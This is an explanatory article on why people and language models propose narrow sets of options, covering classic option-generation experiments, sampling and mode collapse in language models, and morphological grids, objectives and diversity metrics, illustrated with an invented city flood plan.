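# Why language models offer familiar options, and how to get a wider set for planning and policy decisions

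## How people and language models come to overlook options

Option generation is the stage of decision-making at which a person or organisation works out what it could do, before comparing the options and choosing one. Psychologists have run experiments on it and on related kinds of problem-solving since the 1940s, usually by giving people a problem and recording which solutions they find and which they miss. Planners, managers and officials now put similar problems to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the answers tend to contain the same few familiar suggestions. People's lists are often short and familiar too, but for somewhat different reasons.

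### Why analysis cannot recover a missing option

An option is a course of action that a decision-maker could take. The option set is the group of options that people put forward for a decision, and the option space is every possible option for that decision. For most practical problems nobody can list the whole option space, so researchers approximate it by pooling many people's ideas.

In a study by the psychologist Charles Gettys, students at the University of Oklahoma proposed remedies for the parking shortage there, and other people scored the pooled proposals for usefulness. *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) reports that 63% of the students proposed a multi-storey car park, an idea that the student newspaper was covering at the time. It scored 77.5 points. Improving the local trolley and transit services scored highest, at 100 points, but only 7% of the students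 proposed it.

Suppose a parking committee's list includes the car park but not the transit services. Even if the committee hires engineers, costs every item and ranks the results without error, it cannot choose an option worth more than 77.5 points. If S is the option set, Ω the option space and u(a) the value of an option a, the best result analysis can deliver is the maximum of u(a) over S, which can never exceed the maximum over Ω. Better analysis improves the estimates of u for the options in S but adds no options to S. Engelmann and Gettys (1983) point out in *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation* that even experts with superior judgement may choose badly if their lists are incomplete. Costing an option does sometimes give an analyst a new idea, but the analyst is then generating options rather than analysing them.

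### What people leave out

In the oldest of the classic experiments, in 1942, the American psychologist Abraham Luchins tested how people choose a method by asking volunteers to measure out quantities of water with three jars. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) gives an example in which jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour off 21 units once and 3 units twice, or B − A − 2C. Luchins first gave people a run of problems that this method solved, and then problems that it also solved but that had a much shorter solution. With jars of 15, 39 and 3 units and a target of 18, for instance, the old method still works, but so does filling A and C and adding them together.

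People who had practised the long formula tended to keep using it, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022), whose title uses the German word for a mental set. When Luchins told them "Don't be blind", more than half found the short solution, but many still did not. A 1950 paper by Luchins and Luchins, quoted by Psychology Software Tools, describes attempts to prevent or weaken the effect as mostly ineffective. Luchins had the impression that extra practice made no difference, but Crooks and McNeil tested groups that solved between 0 and 40 practice problems and found that flexibility fell steadily as practice increased.

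The habit can still be rational, because reusing a method that works saves thought and usually does little harm. Binz and Schulz (2021) reanalysed Luchins's data and found that a model of people using limited mental resources efficiently accounts for the effects.

A water-jar problem has one neat shortcut, unlike most planning problems. Jansson and Smith (1991) ran experiments that more closely resemble planning. They asked student designers, working alone, to design a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind users and a disposable spill-proof coffee cup. Some students received only the written brief, while others also saw a picture of an existing solution with deliberate flaws, including features that contradicted the brief. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* recounts that students who had seen a picture used features like those in it more often than the others did,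 and copied the flaws too. They continued to do so even when told to avoid particular flawed features.

Jansson and Smith called this design fixation and defined it as "blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts" (quoted in *Where next for fixation*, 2017). More broadly, fixation is the tendency of a familiar or earlier idea to shape later ones. Anyone who opens a planning meeting by handing round last year's plan is repeating the picture condition. Explaining fixation may work better than forbidding a feature. In *Overcoming Design Fixation Through Education and Creativity Methods* (2013), Howard, Maier and colleagues gave the 1991 problems to 12 teams of master's students and found that teaching teams about fixation reduced the copying (p = 0.025). Twelve teams is a small sample, so the result is worth following up but not yet strong enough to rely on.

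Luchins and Jansson and Smith gave people the idea that got in the way, but Gettys's students missed good options without being given one. They played representatives to the parking committee, had unlimited time, and were asked to write down every action that occurred to them, good or bad. The research team combined the answers into a tree, with broad strategies as limbs (build new spaces, move people by other means, change the rules) and distinct actions as branches. The typical student listed 11.2 actions. Raters saw some positive value in about 4.4 of them, and two or three were good enough for serious consideration, compared with 25 in the combined tree.

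The usual reference for this work is the journal version, *An evaluation of human act generation performance* by Gettys, Pliske and colleagues (1987), but the 1983 report also covers follow-up studies that tested the obvious objections. Lack of effort does not explain the gap, because students who could earn up to a dollar for each good action did about as well as unpaid students, and paying for quantity helped only a little. The choice of raters does not explain it either, because scores from parking experts led to the same conclusion as scores from students. The pool also understates the range of options, because any action that no student thought of is missing from the tree. The scores are still opinions about proposals such as the car park and the transit line, which nobody built and compared.

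The students had little idea how many good actions they had missed. When asked, they typically guessed about three. Gettys wrote that people feel "fat and happy" about their lists when they ought to feel "thin and worried", and attributed both the omissions and the overconfidence to memory. An action that people fail to recall when making a list also doesn't come to mind when they estimate how many are missing.

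A later experiment in the series shows that the students already knew much of what they had left out. Only 10% had thought of painting the parking bay lines closer together, although everyone has squeezed one more book on to a shelf. When students said they had run out of ideas, the team gave some a general strategy, in effect "find more parking without building any", and others a specific example, such as repainting the lines.

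| | General strategies as cues | Specific instances as cues |
|---|---|---|
| Broad strategies covered before the cue (of 6) | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Further strategies covered after it | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Distinct actions listed before the cue (of 40) | 8.2 | 7.2 |
| Further actions listed after it | 3.4 | 1.3 |

Students could turn a general strategy into actions, but they rarely worked back from an instance to the strategy behind it. The table shows that before any cue, students had touched on half to two-thirds of the broad strategies but only about a fifth of the distinct actions, so their lists were more varied than the number of missing actions suggests. Time alone helped little, as students who came back a week later mostly added variations on what they had already written.

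Twelve graduate students in psychology were an exception. Engelmann and Gettys asked them how their department could keep attracting good graduate students. The students listed an average of 26 distinct actions each, and 10 of the 12 included the top-rated one, giving students more money. They also did well on a problem outside their field. They scored about twice as high as undergraduates on a standard test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, and Engelmann and Gettys attribute their results to that ability rather than to expertise. In earlier work, car mechanics and curriculum advisers had produced lists of possible explanations nearly as incomplete as those of laypeople.

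### When a short list is enough

Research on the order in which options come to mind complicates the suggestion above that people should keep listing for longer. In *The shape of option generation in open-ended decision problems*, Srinivasan, Acierno and Phillips (2022) gave 477 people everyday predicaments, such as a partner who needs a medicine the household cannot afford, and asked them for six or eight possible actions, one at a time. They used a language model to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so they could measure how far apart two answers were.

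People's first answers were the most alike, and their later answers varied more. The first answers were also the best on average, whether participants rated how good or rational they were, or a program scored how positive the wording was. Much of what a longer list adds is filler, because each person's later answers drifted towards responses that fit any predicament, such as "do nothing" or asking somebody for help.

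The correlations behind these statements are very high, several above 0.9 in absolute value, but each is calculated from only six or eight averages, one for each place in the order. They describe the trend across those averages but don't show how often a person's seventh idea is better than the first. That matters for anyone drawing up an option set, because each addition can lower a list's average quality, while the quality of its best item can only rise or stay the same. Gettys's figures are compatible with these: most students' additional ideas were poor, and the top-rated idea was still missing from 93% of the lists.

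Whether to stop searching early depends on the decision. If the problem resembles many earlier ones and a mistake is easy to undo, the first two or three ideas are probably good enough, and looking for a tenth wastes time. But when a decision commits a budget for ten years, finding one better option justifies sifting through many others.

The different ideas people come up with depend partly on how they move from one option to the next. In *Naturalistic action sampling as foraging in the option space* (2025), Dracheva and Phillips gave 134 people three minutes to list options for each of three predicaments, with extra pay for every option after the seventh. They later excluded 7 participants whose keystrokes and pasted text suggested possible use of AI. Participants pressed a key whenever an option came to mind, so the researchers could measure the thinking time before each one. Most of the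 time, participants moved from one option to a similar one, but they occasionally jumped to a different cluster of options.

Dracheva and Phillips liken this to an animal that feeds in one patch and then moves to another. The comparison holds up better as a loose description than as a mathematical model. Foraging theory predicts that the chance of a step of length *l* falls as *l* to the power −µ, with µ between 1 and 3. The exponents for thinking times were in that range, but a lognormal curve, which is also heavy-tailed, fitted the times better in most scenarios. The exponents for distances in meaning were above 3 in four of the six scenarios. In an exploratory analysis, thinking slowed the longer people stayed in a new cluster. Yet people were quickest just before a jump, which doesn't fit well with the idea that they leave a cluster because they have run out of options there.

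A machine can fail in a similar way without having a human memory. *Similar failures of consideration arise in human and machine planning* (Zhang, Langenkamp and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which players protect cargo from moving trains. In practice rounds, flipping a switch to divert a train was often useful, and pushing cargo in front of one was pointless. In two new situations in the test rounds, players found the best move 94.5% of the time when it was to divert a train onto less valuable cargo, but 62.5% of the time when it was to push less valuable cargo into the train's path to save more valuable cargo. The second figure was only 36.9% in another experiment with a seven-second limit. After players found the pushing move once, they were more likely to find it again.

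The team then built a planner in which a neural network, trained on the same mix of practice puzzles, estimated which moves looked promising, and a second program simulated those moves first. With few simulations, the planner also missed the push. Without the trained network, it was not particularly prone to this mistake. The planner is not a language model, so the result does not apply directly to language models, but it shows that searching first among the options past experience favors is enough to produce the failure in software.

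### How a language model writes a list

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its list of options is whatever that text contains, rather than the result of searching a memory of actions.

Developers first pre-train a language model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, on an enormous body of web pages, books and other text. At each point the network predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. A model with only this training is called a base model. Given the words "To ease the parking shortage, the university should", it continues roughly as such sentences usually do. An option that thousands of articles mention therefore starts with an advantage over one that appears in a single consultant's report, regardless of which suits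 the university better.

In the next stage, post-training, developers show the model examples of helpful answers, then let it write its own and reinforce those that human raters or automatic graders prefer. This turns a model that continues text into an assistant that answers questions, often with a numbered list. It also makes some answers more likely and others less likely, and researchers suspect it is one cause of the sameness of models' answers.

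When someone asks a question, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. It adds the token to the text and repeats the procedure. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the leaders. If z_i is the score of token i and T the temperature, the probability of that token is

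p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Suppose three words could come next, and at a temperature (T) of 1 "build" has a probability of 60%, "expand" 30% and "charge" 10%. At T = 0.5 the probabilities become 78%, 20% and 2%; at T = 2 they are 47%, 33% and 19%. As T approaches zero, the software picks "build" every time. Temperature changes the probabilities but not their order, so "build" is always the most likely word. Temperature also acts on words rather than ideas. "Build" might lead to a car park or a shuttle network, and a higher setting can disrupt a sentence's grammar as easily as it varies the content.

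Every prediction depends on the text already in the session, meaning a single conversation that starts with no memory of others. That text includes the developer's instructions, the user's question, any pasted documents, the part of the list already written, and the working notes that recent models often write before they answer. Once the first item reads "Build a multi-storey car park", the model is unlikely to write the same item again, because lists in its training text rarely repeat items, but other construction projects may well become more likely. A user who mentions that the committee already leans towards a car park has given the model something like the picture in Jansson and Smith's experiment.

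Opening a new session clears all this away, but the new session starts from the same probabilities as the last. Gettys's students, by contrast, each drew on different memories, and their pooled ideas filled a tree with forty branches. Asking one model the same question in fifty sessions gives fifty draws from one distribution. An option with a 2% chance of appearing in any one list has a 36% chance of being absent from all fifty. Deng, Brucks and Toubia have compared people and models with this difference in mind.

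### Fixation, mode collapse and homogenisation

Writers on the subject use several words for sameness, often interchangeably, although they refer to different things and call for different tests.

Fixation happens when a person, or a model within one session, produces an early idea and the later ones stay close to it. It lowers within-session diversity, which is the range of options in a single session. A reader can spot it in a single list, for example when seven of eight proposals are about construction.

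Mode collapse occurs when a model's answers concentrate on a few likely ones even though many would be valid. It shows most clearly in between-session diversity, which is how much the options differ from one session to another. If twenty fresh sessions all propose a car park, a shuttle, a price rise and a timetable change, the model has collapsed on to those four options, and asking it again will not help much. A user who sees only one of these lists may think it is broad and see nothing wrong with it.

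Homogenisation is the growing likeness of outputs or choices across models, users or organisations. For example, twenty universities might consult five different models, get broadly similar lists and all commission the same shuttle. Mode collapse can contribute to this, as can consultants who move from client to client, but mode collapse does not make the universities' choices more alike if they ignore the models' advice. Homogenisation is the hardest of these to notice, because a university that looks only at its own list has nothing to compare it with.

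## Mapping the possible options before asking a model

A planner who maps the possible options before asking a model can compare the model's list with that map. The classic method is general morphological analysis, which the astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed at the California Institute of Technology in the 1940s. The planner identifies the decisions that any option would involve, lists the possible choices for each, and then combines those choices into whole options.

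### Building a morphological grid

*Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) describes how Zwicky looked for new types of telescope in 1948. He listed recording devices (photographic plates, ionisation chambers, photocells), ways light could interact with the optical parts (reflection, refraction, diffraction), and so on. Combining one entry from each list gave a type of telescope, whether or not anybody had built it. In 1962 he did the same for propulsion systems, using six lists of two to four entries each, which combine into 576 types.

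Each list is a dimension of the problem, and its entries are the dimension's values. The table that holds them is a morphological grid. One value from each dimension makes a configuration, which is a complete option. If dimension i has v_i values, a grid with n dimensions contains

N = v_1 × v_2 × … × v_n

configurations. Five dimensions with four values each give 1,024 configurations, and nine give 262,144, far more than anyone will read.

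Tom Ritchey of the Swedish Morphological Society, who has applied the method to policy problems since the 1990s, avoids this by judging pairs of values instead of whole configurations. If two values are incompatible, every configuration that contains both is ruled out. The number of pairs is the sum of v_i × v_j over every two dimensions, so it grows much more slowly than the number of configurations. The five-dimension grid has 160 pairs and the nine-dimension grid has 576. *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) sets out the procedure and the grounds on which a group may rule out a pair.

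Some pairs are logically contradictory. In a study of Sweden's bomb shelters, giving everybody the same quality of shelter was incompatible with building only in the largest cities. Other pairs conflict with what people know about the world, such as dealing with earthquakes by preventing them. A group may also reject a possible pair because it is unwise or wrong. Swedish fire chiefs pointed out that every brigade could be given specialised equipment for chemical accidents without the training to use it, but that this was bad policy. Ritchey calls these grounds for rejecting a pair formal, empirical and normative.

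### A flood plan with 240 configurations

Suppose an invented city on a river has to write a flood plan. Its planners settle on four dimensions.

| Physical approach | Who pays | Legal instrument | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood walls along the river | City budget | Works on land the city owns | Finish within five years |
| Water storage upstream | National grant | Building rules for new and renovated property | Work in stages over 20 years |
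| Parks, ponds and porous paving that absorb rain | Charge on properties at risk | Voluntary agreements with landowners | Prepare now, act when the river reaches a trigger level |
| Flood-proofing of private buildings | Property developers | Compulsory purchase | |
| Moving private homes off the flood plain | | | |

A dimension belongs in the table if the city has a choice there and a different choice would make a different plan. Money and law have their own columns because they can change the proposal, though engineers tend to settle the physical design first and treat the rest as administration. For example, a wall that the whole city pays for is a different proposal from one that riverside households pay for. Timing has a column because the city can choose to wait for a trigger, which people easily mistake for indecision.

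Three values are enough for timing. Ritchey's test is whether the group judges neighbouring values differently. If "within five years" and "within six years" get the same verdict in every pair, they are one value. A value needs splitting if nobody can judge it without asking "what kind?". "Engineering works", for instance, would combine walls with reservoirs, which need different land and different laws. When a group disagrees about the level of detail, Ritchey recommends starting with the longer list and using the pair check to decide.

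The grid has 16 values and 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 240 configurations. Taking the dimensions two at a time gives 20 + 20 + 15 + 16 + 12 + 12 = 95 pairs of values, which a small group can review in an afternoon. The planners strike out ten of the pairs.

| Pair | Reason | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Flood-proofing + works on city land | Private buildings stand on private land | Formal |
| Moving homes + works on city land | The homes stand on private land | Formal |
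| Flood-proofing + compulsory purchase | Flood-proofing leaves the buildings with their owners | Formal |
| Moving homes + building rules | Rules for new and renovated property do not move residents | Formal |
| Flood walls + building rules | Rules for single buildings do not produce a continuous wall | Empirical |
| Upstream storage + building rules | The land lies outside the city, where its rules do not apply | Empirical |
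| Moving homes + within five years | Buying the homes and rehousing people takes longer | Empirical |
| Building rules + within five years | The rules take effect only as owners build or renovate | Empirical |
| National grant + waiting for a trigger | The grant has a spending deadline | Empirical |
| Developers pay + compulsory purchase | The city should not force sales with money from firms that could profit from the land | Normative |

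We can count the remaining configurations by taking each combination of physical approach and legal instrument in turn. For example, flood walls on city land can be combined with four payers and three timings, which makes 12 configurations. One of these would mean holding a national grant while waiting for a trigger, so it is excluded, leaving 11. Repeating this for every combination gives 127 configurations, or 53% of the grid.

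| | City land | Building rules | Agreements | Compulsory purchase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood walls | 11 | 0 | 11 | 8 | 30 |
| Upstream storage | 11 | 0 | 11 | 8 | 30 |
| Parks, ponds and paving | 11 | 7 | 11 | 8 | 37 |
| Flood-proofing | 0 | 7 | 11 | 0 | 18 |
| Moving homes | 0 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 33 | 14 | 51 | 29 | 127 |

According to Ritchey, only 1% to 10% of configurations survive in most grids, so 53% is high. The flood grid is small, and its planners struck out only clear conflicts. Ritchey does not consider a high share a fault in itself, since grids about the distant future also keep many configurations when there is little anyone can confidently rule out.

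The planners can inspect the remaining configurations more easily if they fix one value and look at what can still go with it. If they fix moving homes, 12 configurations remain, one of which combines voluntary agreements, the city budget and waiting for a trigger. Under that option, the city would sign contracts now with owners who agree to sell if the river reaches a certain level. Few people would suggest this when asked for ideas about flooding, but the planners can find it by working through the grid.

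Reading the surviving configurations also reveals conflicts that checking pairs misses. Developers could help pay for upstream storage over 20 years, a national grant could pay for it within five, and developers could pay for some ponds within five. But a handful of developers probably couldn't finance a whole reservoir in five years. Two of the 127 configurations pass the pair check despite this problem.

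### How a badly drawn grid hides options

A pair of values should be excluded only if the two conflict directly. Excluding "developers pay" with "within five years" to deal with the reservoir would remove the two bad configurations, but also five others that might work, including developers paying for ponds on city land. Ritchey often sees newcomers make this mistake. They look for a conflict in every part of the table and end up excluding pairs that clash only because of a third value.

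Planners can also present a preference as a fact. Dropping the flood plan's only normative objection, about developers and compulsory purchase, would bring back 11 configurations. A council might well agree with the objection, but it can do so only if the planners wrote down the reason and labelled it as normative. Ritchey insists on recording reasons during the session, because people forget them quickly, and on marking pairs that need a decision from senior managers, who stay out of the sessions because they tend to dominate. Doubtful pairs get a middle mark. The planners might use it for the pair that combines moving homes with making the properties at risk pay for it, because each home moved leaves one fewer property to pay.

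Options left out of the grid are harder to notice. The first column of the flood plan is "physical approach", so none of the 240 configurations is a warning system, an evacuation plan or an insurance scheme. Adding a value such as "no physical work" would make room for them and raise the total to 288. Ritchey's software requires an extra value like this, "none of the above" or "not relevant", whenever a group finds that nothing in one dimension fits a value in another. He also tells groups to keep values that look dubious, because a value struck out later leaves a record, unlike one omitted at the start.

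A grid with one value per dimension also excludes mixtures, though a real city might build walls in the centre and move homes elsewhere. If the planners allowed any combination of the five physical approaches, that column would have 31 entries and the grid would have 1,488 configurations. Drawing separate grids for different districts is usually simpler.

Álvarez and Ritchey give examples from about 80 published articles that use morphological analysis, on subjects from racing hydroplanes to defence policy. Such examples cannot show whether groups with a grid find more good options than groups without one. The best experimental support for using a grid is indirect. General strategies helped Gettys's students more than specific examples did, and the values in a grid resemble those strategies.

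### Starting from objectives

Value-focused thinking, which the decision analyst Ralph Keeney set out in 1992, starts from what people want to achieve. A planner lists the objectives, separates those that matter in themselves from those that are only means to something else, and then looks for ways to achieve each one. For the flood plan, "prevent deaths" leads to sirens, evacuation drills and a register of residents who need help to leave, and "keep the hospital open" leads to moving its generators out of the basement. None of these fits any of the five physical approaches, so a list of objectives is also a good way to check a grid for missing options.

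*Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives* (Siebert and Keeney, 2015) reports five studies of important decisions in people's own lives. In the first, participants identified less than half of their options, and the ones they overlooked were on average as good as the ones they listed. In the other four, people prompted with objectives came up with more and better options. The result on overlooked options is more encouraging than the finding by Srinivasan and colleagues that ideas get worse as a list goes on. The two may be compatible, because an option that somebody overlooks is not necessarily like the ideas they would have added by continuing their list.

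*Can Novices Create Alternatives of the Same Quality as Experts?* (2016) found that the prompts improved the options that both experienced and inexperienced people came up with, partly because participants considered more objectives.

The experiments agree less about quantity. In *Understanding the Role of Value-Focused Thinking in Idea Management*, Selart and Johansen compared employees who worked from objectives with others who worked from the available alternatives. Those who worked from objectives produced fewer ideas, but judges rated their ideas as more creative and innovative. Selart and Johansen suggest that effort and motivation may have played a part. A planner who wants a long, good list could collect ideas freely first and bring in the objectives afterwards, although neither experiment tested that order.

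The method also needs a good list of objectives, and people forget those too. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to list what had mattered in choosing where to study. The students then saw a master list of 28 objectives, ticked the ones that were relevant to them, and marked which of these they had already written down. Among the 62 who completed the task correctly, students ticked 13.6 objectives on average, of which 7.6 were missing from their own lists. Some of the missing objectives may have been trivial, because it is easy to tick items on a printed list. But the students also ranked their objectives, and 71% had failed to list at least one of their top five, while one in ten had missed the most important one.

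Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) tested several remedies in a later set of experiments, reported in *Improving the generation of decision objectives*. Giving people the names of categories raised the number of objectives they listed without lowering the quality, and so did challenging them to do better while warning them that important objectives were missing. Sample objectives helped less, as did a challenge without the warning. For a flood plan, headings such as "safety", "household finances" and "the river itself" are probably more useful than a few sample objectives.

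### Options from an optimisation model

Planners of energy systems, land use or infrastructure often have a numerical model that finds the cheapest design. Since the early 1980s, researchers have used such models to generate alternatives as well. The computer first finds the lowest possible cost, f*. It then searches for designs that are as different as possible while costing only slightly more:

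minimise Σ w_i x_i, subject to f(x) ≤ (1 + ε) f*.

Here x_i is the amount of a component, such as heat pump capacity, and w_i is a weight the researcher sets. If the cheapest plan costs €100 million and ε is 0.1, any plan up to €110 million qualifies. A positive weight on heat pumps makes the computer find the qualifying plan that uses them least, and a negative weight finds the one that uses them most. Repeating this with other weights produces plans that cost about the same but look very different.

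The weights usually reflect what the modeller finds interesting. In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) based them on stakeholders' objectives instead. They studied how Ruhr University Bochum in Germany could supply its campus with carbon-free energy by 2045. They interviewed 16 people, including managers, students, staff and energy experts, and turned the answers into 11 measures, such as running costs, campus space and lorry deliveries. For nearly every measure, they identified the technologies that raise it and those that keep it low. They then had the computer maximise or minimise the use of each group, with costs capped at between 1% and 30% above the minimum.

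This produced 691 alternatives, counting the cheapest plan and some duplicates. Eleven stakeholders then stated how much each measure mattered to them, so the team could rank all the plans for each person. The cheapest plan ranked between about 50th and 200th. No plan was in everybody's top tenth, but a deep geothermal plant and waste heat from the university's data centre were used at full capacity in every plan in any stakeholder's top tenth.

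Bergup and colleagues also checked whether using objectives had widened the range. It gave a wider spread of investment costs, staffing needs, technical difficulty and campus land use than the usual practice of varying one technology at a time. On the other measures, the usual practice already covered almost the whole range. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because it supplied 560 of the plans and the usual practice only 130. The new method also varied how much equipment the university would install, while the usual practice varied only how much energy each technology would generate.

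Stakeholders suggested two other options in the interviews, a heat store and waste heat from a nearby sewage works. The team had no cost data for either and left them out, so nobody could find them by searching the 691 plans. An optimisation model of the flood plan would have the same limitation. It could vary wall height and upstream storage volume far more finely than a grid, but its results would not include the conditional contracts to buy homes unless someone had programmed them in.

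### When a language model helps with the grid

Filling a grid takes knowledge and patience, so it looks like a good job for a language model. *A LLM-augmented Morphological Analysis Approach for Conceptual Design* (2024), a Design Research Society paper by Liuqing Chen and colleagues, splits the work into decomposition, generation and combination. The model helps break a product into functions, proposes ways to perform each one, and comments on whether the designer's chosen combination would work. The designer selects and edits at every stage.

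*Enhancing Conceptual Design with LLM-Augmented Morphological Analysis*, a blog summary of the experiment, reports better designs and a lighter mental load with a model-assisted grid. Fifteen professional designers in three groups each designed an automatic cat feeder. Designs made with the model-assisted grid scored 3.61 out of 5 on average, against 3.31 with an ordinary grid and 3.22 with free use of GPT-4. With so few designers in each group, a gap of 0.3 points is only suggestive. The score combined novelty, feasibility, usability and functionality. The variety of solutions came up only in a questionnaire about the designers' experience, so the experiment leaves open whether they considered a wider range of options.

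A newer trial measured something closer to breadth but did not use a grid. In *Comparing TRIZ and brainstorming in human–agent design collaboration*, Ge, Huang and colleagues (2025) had 32 experienced designers hold eight-minute design conversations, 16 with a chatbot and 16 with a senior human designer. Each designer did one task by brainstorming and one with TRIZ, a method that matches engineering conflicts to a catalogue of inventive principles. Expert judges gave the designers who worked with a chatbot higher marks for fluency and flexibility, roughly the number and variety of ideas, while those who worked with a person did better on originality. The marks describe individual sessions, so they don't show whether the 16 chatbot users ended up with similar designs.

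*The Ramon Llull's Thinking Machine for Automated Ideation* (2025) comes closest to testing random combinations of values. Its system collects elements of research ideas, combines them, and has a language model write up the combinations. Random combinations gave the most diverse ideas but made them less relevant, while combinations of the most fashionable elements gave the most similar ideas. The diversity score was the number of different words in the titles divided by the total number of words, so it measures vocabulary more than ideas. The loss of relevance is what one would expect from a grid without a consistency check, so the trial would be worth repeating with one.

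None of these trials compared the values in a model's grid with those in a grid that people drew. But in *LLM for Generating Design Solutions* (2024), GPT-4's solutions to five design problems were less diverse than those of people recruited online, and a model that omits an approach when listing solutions may well omit it when listing values. Suppose it leaves "moving private homes" out of the flood grid. The other values still make 192 configurations, 115 of which survive the pair check. People could easily mistake this for a thorough search, since Gettys's students were overconfident about much shorter lists. Using the model to check pairs adds another risk, since it may reject a combination merely because it is unusual.

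It therefore makes sense to write down the dimensions and a first set of values before consulting a model. People can then ask the model to add values to one dimension at a time, in several fresh sessions, and compare the additions with their objectives. They can also use the finished grid to score a model's list of options. Deng, Brucks and Toubia scored product ideas in a similar way in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), sorting them by industry, psychological need and product form.

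## Measuring how much of the option space a list covers

Once planners have a grid, they can score a model's list by noting which value each option takes in each dimension. Suppose the city with the flood plan asks each of two models for ten options that specify who pays, which legal instrument applies and when the work happens. The table shows two invented answers, with each option's configuration in brackets. "Ponds" is short for parks, ponds and porous paving.

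| | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raise the old town's embankment (walls, city budget, city land, 5 years) | Build a wall along the quays (walls, city budget, city land, 5 years) |
| 2 | Build a concrete wall at the docks (walls, city budget, city land, 5 years) | Pay farmers upstream to let fields flood (storage, national grant, agreements, 20 years) |
| 3 | Put glass barriers on the promenade (walls, city budget, city land, 5 years) | Make developers dig ponds on new estates (ponds, developers, building rules, 20 years) |
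| 4 | Wall off the industrial estate (walls, national grant, city land, 5 years) | Subsidise flood barriers for front doors (flood-proofing, city budget, agreements, 5 years) |
| 5 | Extend the walls downstream in stages (walls, national grant, city land, 20 years) | Charge households at risk for ponds in city parks (ponds, charge, city land, 5 years) |
| 6 | Dig a pond in the riverside park (ponds, city budget, city land, 5 years) | Buy riverside homes from willing owners (moving homes, national grant, agreements, 20 years) |
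| 7 | Plant rain gardens in city squares (ponds, city budget, city land, 5 years) | Make developers flood-proof buildings they renovate (flood-proofing, developers, building rules, 20 years) |
| 8 | Repave one city car park a year (ponds, city budget, city land, 20 years) | Force the sale of farmland for a reservoir (storage, city budget, compulsory purchase, 20 years) |
| 9 | Build a reservoir on city land upstream (storage, national grant, city land, 20 years) | Have developers fund forced sales of riverside homes (moving homes, developers, compulsory purchase, 5 years) |
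| 10 | Restore the city's wetland upstream (storage, national grant, city land, 20 years) | Hold the national grant until the river rises, then make each owner build a piece of wall (walls, national grant, building rules, trigger) |

### Scoring the lists against the grid

Deng, Brucks and Toubia score sets of ideas in three ways in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, and all three work on a planning grid. They count the distinct values that a set reaches, count its distinct configurations, and work out on how many dimensions two ideas differ on average. If x_ik is the value that option i takes in dimension k, x_i is the option's whole configuration, and the list has n options, then

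values reached = Σ_k |{x_1k, …, x_nk}|

configurations reached = |{x_1, …, x_n}|

mean difference = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ_{i<j} Σ_k [x_ik ≠ x_jk].

The vertical bars mean the number of different items in a set, and the square bracket equals 1 when two values differ and 0 when they match.

The ten options in List A make 45 pairs. The city pays for six options and the national grant pays for four, so 6 × 4 = 24 pairs differ on who pays. In addition, 31 pairs differ on the physical approach, 24 on timing and none on the legal instrument. That makes 79 differences over 45 pairs, or an average of 1.76 per pair.

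| | List A | List B | List B without options 9 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct values (of 16) | 8 | 16 | 15 |
| Distinct configurations | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Mean number of dimensions on which two options differ (of 4) | 1.76 | 3.16 | 3.07 |

List A has ten proposals but only six distinct plans. For example, the embankment, the dock wall and the glass barriers are the same plan in different places. Knowing which values are missing from the list is more useful to a planner than the coverage score. Every option in List A uses land the city already owns and money from one of two public budgets, so a planner could then ask for options that use private land or other sources of funding.

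Each measure can mislead if planners use it alone. Five well-chosen options could cover all 16 values and still leave out 122 of the 127 workable configurations. The count of configurations treats two plans that differ only in timing as if they were as different as a wall and a buy-out. A list with very few distinct options can have a high mean difference. For example, a list made up of five copies of List B's first option and five of its sixth, which differ on all four dimensions, contains only two distinct plans, but its mean difference is 2.22, well above List A's.

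The scores also depend on the labels. Deng, Brucks and Toubia had one language model label every idea and a second repeat the work. The labels matched 76.9% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was lowest on which psychological need a product served. Planners could have two people label the options separately, without knowing which model wrote them, and leave a cell blank if an option doesn't specify who pays. An option that fits no value, such as a flood warning system, belongs on a separate list. Deng, Brucks and Toubia expanded their scheme from 21 to 28 categories, partly because some common kinds of idea didn't fit any of the original ones.

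### Counting only options that could work

Options 9 and 10 in List B both fail the pair check, because each contains two of the pairs that the planners struck out, such as developers' money with compulsory purchase. Without them, the list no longer covers the trigger value, because its only plan to wait for the river to rise was one of these two, which the city couldn't carry out.

Any measure of variety has this problem, since nonsense differs from everything else on a list. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, therefore define two quantities. Validity is the probability that a model's answer is acceptable. Diversity is how evenly the model spreads its acceptable answers over all those that exist:

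diversity = exp(H) / |V|, where H = −Σ p_i ln p_i.

Here V is the set of valid answers, p_i is the share of the model's valid answers that are answer i, and H is the entropy of these shares, which measures how even they are. The exponential of H is an effective number of answers. It equals the number of different answers when all are equally common and is lower when a few dominate. List A has six configurations but an effective number of 5.5, because three of its ten options share one configuration and two other configurations appear twice each.

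V has 127 members on the flood grid, so List A scores 100% for validity and 4.3% for diversity, while List B scores 80% for validity and 6.3% for diversity. A list of ten can score at most 7.9% for diversity, so the diversity score becomes informative only when planners pool many sessions.

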